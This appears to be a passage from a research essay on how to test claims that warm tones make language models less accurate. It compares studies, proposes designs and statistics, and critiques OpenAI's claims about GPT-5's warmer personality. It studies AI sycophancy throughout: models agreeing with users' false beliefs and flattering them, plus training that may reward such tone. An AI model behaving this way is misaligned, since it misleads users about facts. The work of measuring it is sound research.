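This can't easily explain the whole conflict. If warm rewriting had no effect in Qwen-32B, $D$ would be −10.8, and cold rewriting would have to add 10.3 points to bring the total to −0.5. Under the same assumption, it would have to add over 11 points in Llama-70B. A concise style might help that much, but it seems more likely that the studies differ in how much damage the conversations did, how much the warmth did, or both.

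| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617, seen twice | 15,870, seen once |
| Learning rate, open models | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Models with a control | Qwen-32B, Llama-70B, GPT-4o | Three 8B models |
| Control replies | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Original ChatGPT replies |
| Answers on shared question sets | Free text | Multiple choice, or exact match for TriviaQA |
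| Marking of those answers | GPT-4o, lenient | Fixed rules |

The first four differences could all have made the conversations more damaging in the second study. Its models were trained on about five times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate, so training probably changed them more. They were also much smaller, and the only model to lose much ability in the *Nature* study was the 8B Llama, which had no cold control. The original replies came from versions of ChatGPT that people were using by 2023. Imitating them may well teach a newer model bad habits that GPT-4o's rewriting would partly remove. DeepSeek-R1 might be harmed most, since it normally reasons at length before answering, and it did lose 27 points in mathematics after training on the original replies.

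The answer format could have hidden harm from warmth, because a model that has to return a letter cannot reassure the user or treat a conspiracy theory as an intriguing possibility. Ibrahim and colleagues also found almost no harm on multiple-choice questions, except in Llama-8B, and most of the harm they found was in free text. The studies may therefore agree on this point more than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues also did not test the ShareGPT-trained models with sad users, where the earlier study had found its largest effects.

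According to their abstract, warmth "is not the root cause", but the evidence supports a narrower claim. In small models on short-answer tests, training on the warm rewrites did little more damage than training on the original conversations. The *Nature* study is good evidence that larger models trained on warm replies make more errors in free text than models trained on cold ones. Neither study establishes how training larger models on warm replies, rather than the original ones, affects their free-text answers.

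Both studies also left the developers' original RLHF unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during that training, and that fine-tuning then amplifies the habit. They also suggest that the habit could come from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind. With the original RLHF held constant, both explanations predict the same results in these experiments.

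## How to test a claim about tone

Ibrahim et al. and Shi et al. added warmth to finished models and measured what changed. People cite experiments like these to support claims about one product, warmth in general, or RLHF, and each kind of claim needs a different comparison.

### Three claims and their minimum comparisons

Suppose a company adds "be warm and supportive" to the system prompt of its health chatbot, and the error rate rises from 20% to 22%. The company can claim that this instruction makes this chatbot worse, which is a *product claim*. Saying that the warmth of the replies caused the errors would be a *warmth claim*, and saying that RLHF taught the model to make errors when asked to be warm would be a *training claim*.

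| Claim | Minimum comparison |
|---|---|
| Product | The same chatbot on the same questions, with and without the instruction |
| Warmth | A warm instruction against others that match it in everything but tone, with evidence that the replies differ in warmth |
| Training | The same model before and after preference training, each under a neutral and a warm prompt |

The company can act on the product claim without knowing the cause. If "supportive" lowered accuracy and "warm" was harmless, deleting the line still fixes the problem. But the company would then be wrong to tell other companies that warmth lowers accuracy.

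### Instructions that differ only in tone

To test the warmth claim, the company could try three instructions of eleven words each:

- Warm: "Answer in a warm, friendly manner, as a caring person would."
- Cold: "Answer in a cool, detached manner, as a distant person would."
- Neutral: "Answer in your usual manner, as you would on any day."

The test needs the cold version because a model that is warm by default has little room to get warmer. The neutral version shows whether adding any sentence at all changes the answers. Gupta and colleagues' study of pushback used a similar control, a sentence of matching length that gave no instruction. The company should also keep its original prompt as a fourth condition, since that is the right baseline for the product claim.

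None of these sentences tells the model to validate feelings or offer reassurance. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm prompt did, so a model could have become more agreeable just by following the prompt. Gupta and colleagues' general procedure for such problems is to find whatever else changes along with the feature of interest, hold it fixed, and run the condition that the original experiment left out, which no reanalysis of the old data can replace.

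### Several wordings of each tone

Even matched sentences differ in more than tone. A model might associate "a caring person" with nurses, for example. Researchers who test only one warm sentence can't separate the effect of its warmth from its other effects.

In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) measure how easily a model's verdict changes. They gave nine open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, eight versions of each item from three of ELEPHANT's datasets. One version was neutral. Six each added a line in which the user sounded confident, sounded unsure, asked for reassurance, mentioned that others agreed, expressed distress or offered a counter-framing. The eighth added an instruction to judge independently.

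They label each reply 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if not. An item's sensitivity score is the average difference between labels over all 28 pairs of versions. If $m$ of the eight replies are sycophantic, this comes to

$$\text{SPSS}=\frac{m(8-m)}{28}.$$

The score is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict, 0.25 if one version changes the verdict, and 0.57 if the versions split evenly. Requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often increased sycophancy, while the counter-framing and the instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it. Some models were highly sycophantic but barely responded to the cues, because they sided with the user however the user framed the situation.

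A high score isn't always bad, though. A model that follows the instruction to judge independently scores higher than one that ignores it. Randomness also raises the score. A model that flipped a coin to decide whether to side with the user would average 0.5, twice the score of a model swayed by one particular cue on every item.

Huang and colleagues varied what the user wrote, but the same idea works for system prompts. Researchers can count how many verdicts change between two runs of one warm wording, between two warm wordings, and between a warm and a neutral wording. If 9% of verdicts change between the two warm wordings and 10% change between warm and neutral, most of the changes have little to do with warmth. Tone could still have a small effect if the changes from warm to neutral mostly go in one direction.

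Asking more questions doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from wording. Suppose the error rate varies across wordings of the same tone with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With one warm and one neutral wording, the difference between them has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, even with a million questions. With eight wordings of each, that minimum falls to 0.5 points. Researchers can rotate the wordings so that each gets an equal share of the questions, rather than asking every question in every wording.

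### Matching the dose of warmth

A manipulation check should establish that the replies became warmer. People who don't know which prompt produced which reply can compare pairs and choose the reply that seems friendlier and better intentioned. This is safer than relying on one automatic warmth score, because some of these scores match human judgments poorly.

Researchers also need to know how large the change is, especially when they compare methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that system prompts have a "more limited impact" on a model's outputs than changes in post-training. It reports no experiment to support this general claim, and the comparison must depend on the prompt and the amount of training. Shi and colleagues found that one long warm prompt made Llama-3.1-8B more empathetic than fine-tuning on nearly 16,000 conversations did.

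A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning would test each at several strengths. For prompts, strength could be the number of warm statements in the system prompt, much as Miehling and colleagues measure effort by the number of steering statements. For fine-tuning, researchers can save the model at several points during training. They would then plot error rate against measured warmth for both methods and compare the curves at the same level of warmth.

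To test whether warmth makes a model agree with users more, researchers should match the average warmth of whole conditions, measured on a separate set of questions, rather than select individual replies that turned out warm. Readers may find a reply warmer because it agrees with them, so selecting warm replies could also select agreeable ones. Warmth would then appear to cause agreement even if it didn't.

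### Activation steering

Researchers who have a model's weights can also change its tone without adding any words to the prompt. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To make a steering vector for warmth, researchers run the model on warm and cold examples, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of this vector while the model writes a reply:

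$$A_{\text{steered}}=A+\alpha z.$$

Here $A$ represents a token's activations at the chosen layer, $z$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. A positive $\alpha$ should make the reply warmer and a negative one colder. Because $\alpha$ can take any value, it allows much finer steps than light, moderate and strong prompts.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it or encouraged something neutral. They combined each prompt with 20 questions to make the steering vector. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

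| Group of behaviours | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Warmth wasn't one of the 50 behaviours, but it is closest to the personality traits, where steering did slightly better. But across all trials, steered replies averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones, and were little more than half as relevant to the question. So a steered model that gives more wrong answers may just be writing nonsense. Researchers could check this by adding a random vector of the same size, which disturbs the model without making it warmer.

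Bas and Novak found that as the coefficient $\alpha$ increased, most behaviours became stronger up to a low or moderate value and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout. Researchers therefore still have to measure the warmth of the replies rather than infer it from the coefficient.

Steering also differs from prompting in how its effect varies across tokens. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had models process the same reply with and without an instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction, such as one asking Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, and they say such methods often do worse than prompting. They trained a version that adjusts the strength for each token, and it compared well with prompting on two of their three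 benchmarks.

If steering and prompting raised errors equally at the same measured warmth, that would be strong evidence for the warmth claim, because the two methods work so differently. If they didn't, incoherent output or something in the vector besides warmth could explain the difference. A vector made from the prompts "be kind" and "be argumentative" would probably include agreement as well as warmth. A vector made from pairs of replies that make the same points warmly and coldly should isolate warmth better.

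### Errors, agreement and readers' reactions

An instruction to be warm might make a model careless, more agreeable, or both. To find out, researchers can ask each question in three versions. For example, they can ask "Do antibiotics cure colds?" on its own, with "I'm fairly sure they do" added, or with "I'm fairly sure they don't" added.

A model that has become careless should make more errors in all three versions, while one that has become more agreeable should make more errors when the user is wrong and fewer when the user is right. Only the increase in errors beyond the increase on the plain question counts as extra sycophancy, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' figures.

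The model should answer each version several times. Gupta and colleagues took 20 samples per question, with the randomness setting (temperature) at 0.7. If a model gives in to the user on 20% of attempts, its most likely reply is still to hold its position, so a test that records only that reply would measure a rate of 0%.

Readers may trust a warm reply more even if its content is no better. Researchers can separate the effect of manner from the effect of content by restyling replies, which means changing the manner and keeping every claim and recommendation. For example, readers might give the default replies an average of 5.0 out of 7 for trust, the same replies in a warm style 5.6, and the replies the model writes under a warm instruction 5.4. If so, the warm manner raised trust by 0.6, and the changes in content lowered it by 0.2. Without the restyled replies, researchers would find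 only a rise of 0.4 and couldn't explain it.

Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study should list the claims in the warm and plain versions of each answer and discard pairs whose claims differ. Matching the content is difficult because softening "this won't work" to "this might not be the best option" changes the claim as well as the tone. The remaining pairs can also test the grader. If a model judge marks the warm versions wrong more often than the plain ones, the judge must be biased, because the content is the same.

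Researchers can also adjust for length, although a change in length may be part of the instruction's effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model scored 3.0 points higher than its predecessor on HealthBench, a test of health answers, but only 1.8 points higher after an adjustment for its longer replies. The adjusted figure is usually more relevant to a claim about warmth. Researchers should report both figures for a claim about the product, since users receive the longer reply.

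### Four cells for a training claim

Everything so far leaves the model's original training fixed. To test whether preference training changed the effect of a warm prompt, researchers need the model from before that training too. They then have four conditions, shown here with invented rates of agreement with false beliefs:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Warm prompt | Effect of the warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
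| Before preference training | 4% | 8% | +4 points |
| After preference training | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

Write $E$ for the rate in each condition. The difference-in-differences is

$$\big[E(\text{after},\text{warm})-E(\text{after},\text{neutral})\big]-\big[E(\text{before},\text{warm})-E(\text{before},\text{neutral})\big].$$

Preference training increased agreement by 16 points under the neutral prompt. It also increased the effect of asking for warmth by $10-4=6$ points.

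Preference training made the warm prompt's effect larger in percentage points but smaller in log-odds. The warm prompt multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.09 before preference training and by 1.71 afterwards, so the difference-in-differences in log-odds is $\ln 1.71-\ln 2.09$, or about $-0.20$.

Both calculations are correct because they measure different things. The change in percentage points shows how many more users get a reply that wrongly agrees with them. The change in log-odds shows how large the prompt's effect is relative to the model's baseline. Researchers should publish all four rates so that readers can calculate either. If the warm prompt raises agreement in one model and lowers it in the other, there is an interaction on both scales.

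The four cells support a claim about training only if preference training is the sole difference between the two models. Even then, the cause might be some general effect of further training. Researchers could check by training another copy of the earlier model on the same preference data, with both replies in every pair rewritten in the same tone. If the interaction disappears, the raters' preference for a certain tone was probably responsible.

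### Open checkpoints and their limits

Some developers of open models publish the checkpoints this requires. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has released versions of its Tülu and Olmo models saved after SFT, after preference optimisation and after the final stage. Yao et al. and Shapira et al. have compared sycophancy across such stages. Testing checkpoints like these with both a neutral and a warm prompt would fill all four cells.

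The "before" model should usually be the SFT checkpoint, since a base model doesn't treat "be warm" as an instruction. If researchers use a base model, they could attribute the whole difference-in-differences to preference training, though much of it might come from the model learning to follow instructions during SFT. They can show the base model examples of warm conversations instead, but then the two models receive different prompts.

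A clear result in an open model might not apply to a closed one. Open models are usually smaller, and their training mixture may differ from the one a company such as OpenAI uses. A four-cell experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model can show that preference training can produce an interaction, but not that it did so in GPT-6 Astra. Finding the same interaction across several model families and sizes would make that more plausible, but only OpenAI could test it directly.

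### How many questions a test needs

Many tests of tone are too small to find the effects they look for. Researchers usually want at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of questions they need is then roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times V}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the effect and $V$ is the variance of the difference for one question. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

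If a model gets 20% of questions wrong and an instruction changes this by 2 percentage points, then $\delta=0.02$. With a separate set of questions for each prompt, $V$ is about $2\times0.2\times0.8=0.32$, and each set needs about 6,270 questions.

If both prompts get the same questions, only the questions with different results affect the measured difference in accuracy. Suppose 10% differ, with 6% going from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Then $V=0.10-0.02^2$, and about 1,950 questions are enough. If the two prompts produced unrelated results, about 32% of the questions would differ, and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed.

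If 10% of the paired results still differ, a test with 500 questions can reliably detect a change of about 4 points. A test with 50 questions can't reliably detect any change, because even the largest possible change, 10 points if all the differing results went the same way, would take about 71 questions to detect reliably.

Detecting an interaction takes more data because researchers must subtract one uncertain difference from another. If the warm prompt changes 10% of the results in each of two models, and those changes are unrelated, detecting a 2-point interaction takes about 3,900 questions, each asked in all four conditions. These figures assume one answer per question and ignore differences between wordings, so they are minimums for most real studies.

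### Showing that tone has no effect

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. In the GPT-5.5 Instant system card, OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant using an exact paired McNemar test, which uses only the cases where the two models' results differ. This test is good for finding a difference, but OpenAI also calls the models "comparable" wherever the test found no significant difference. In one such category, hate, the share of acceptable replies fell from 90.4% to 82.7%, which means the share of unacceptable replies nearly doubled.

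An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, so researchers must show that any effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, they choose the smallest effect they would care about, say 2 points in either direction. They then run one test for whether the data rule out an increase that large and another for a decrease that large, and can claim equivalence only if the data rule out both. With the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2.

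If the instruction has no effect and 10% of paired results differ, a test needs about 2,140 paired questions for an 80% chance of showing that any effect is within a 2-point margin, but only about 340 for a 5-point margin. Researchers therefore shouldn't choose the margin after seeing the result.

A company that only wants to show that sycophancy hasn't risen can use a non-inferiority test, which rules out increases above a chosen margin but doesn't test for decreases. With the same assumptions and a 2-point margin, the test requires about 1,550 questions.

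Gupta and colleagues backed their claims of no effect with equivalence tests or Bayes factors (which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data). In tests with free-text answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 5.1 points less often when they moved SycEval's format instruction into the question. Qwen3-4B changed by 0.7 points, and an equivalence test supported the claim that the move had no effect on that model.

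### What to report for closed models

A product's tone can change within weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four changes to the tone of ChatGPT's Instant models between 22 January and 16 March 2026, one of them made through the system prompt alone. OpenAI also discovered in early February that it had unintentionally reduced GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time in January.

Researchers should therefore mix the conditions together in random order, so that an unannounced update affects them all. They should also publish:

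- the exact version of the model, and whether they used the app or the API
- the dates of the first and last replies
- every system prompt and user message in full, including the chat template if they can see it
- the temperature, reasoning effort, length limit, and any memory or personality settings
- the number of samples per question, and how they counted refusals
- the version and instructions of any model judge
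- the replies themselves, where privacy allows

The replies may matter most, because a company can withdraw a model at any time, and after that other researchers can only regrade old replies.

### The warmer GPT-5 of August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Some users found it too reserved and professional, so on 15 August OpenAI made its default personality warmer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* say the update "does not show an increase in sycophancy" compared with GPT-5's personality at launch. OpenAI based this claim of no effect on the same internal evaluations it had described in the GPT-5 system card. In a shorter post on X, which BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes, OpenAI said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy".

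This is a product claim about two versions of one chatbot, and OpenAI chose the right baseline, the previous version. But the release note gives no scores, number of conversations or margin of error. The system card gives scores only for the launch version, on a sycophancy test where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These results are good evidence that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o at launch, but they don't cover the update eight days later.

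A score as low as 0.052 also makes small increases hard to rule out. OpenAI describes it as a level of sycophancy, so it may not be a simple rate. If it were a rate, an increase of one percentage point would mean about a fifth more sycophantic replies. Ruling out an increase of that size would take about 6,100 conversations per version, or fewer if OpenAI used the same conversations for both. OpenAI may well have used enough, but readers can't check.

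The definition of sycophancy matters too. In the August note, OpenAI defines it as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". Three months earlier, in its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had said that the problem went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A model could easily do more of these things without flattering users more. The August note also gives "Good question" and "Great start" as examples of the new warmth. A model that offers these compliments whatever the user writes is flattering people, if only mildly.

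Using the same evaluations creates a further problem. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward when it trained GPT-5. It doesn't say whether the same scorer produced the published results. If so, the model had been trained to meet that scorer's standards, and the results wouldn't show any kind of sycophancy that the scorer missed, which training wouldn't have penalized either.

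OpenAI called the change in GPT-5's personality subtle and published no measurement of warmth. The finding that sycophancy didn't rise may be true and useful for that update, but it isn't evidence that warmth in general is harmless. If the update made GPT-5 only slightly warmer, we can infer little about how a much warmer version would behave.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) compares the August 15 version with an update of 3 October that trained the model to respond better to people in distress. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on a test of emotional reliance, and from 27.3% to 92.6% on one about delusions, psychosis and mania. The August scores are less alarming than they look because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran them on the August version only afterwards. OpenAI published no results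 for the launch version, so the effect of the warmer personality on these scores is unknown. The addendum has no sycophancy score.

The two documents allow one rough comparison from before and after the warmth update, on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions. GPT-5's fast model got 46% right both at launch and in the August 15 version, but its hallucination rate rose from 47% to 49%. That rise is of borderline significance if we treat the two runs as separate samples, and OpenAI may have run them under different conditions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of a slight increase in confident errors. It isn't evidence about sycophancy, because the questions contain no false beliefs for the model to agree with.

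OpenAI continued to adjust the tone in the next version. Its November 2025 announcement, *GPT-5.1*, described GPT-5.1 Instant as "now warmer, more intelligent". A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, criticised parts of a sample reply to someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting as "outright problematic glazing" (slang for flattery). That is one reader's opinion of one reply, and OpenAI's intended readers may have found it kind.

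OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so outsiders can no longer rerun the August comparison there. OpenAI could still support its claim by publishing both versions' scores on the same conversations, with a margin of error, a rating of how much warmer the replies became, and a separate result for conversations in which the user stated something false.
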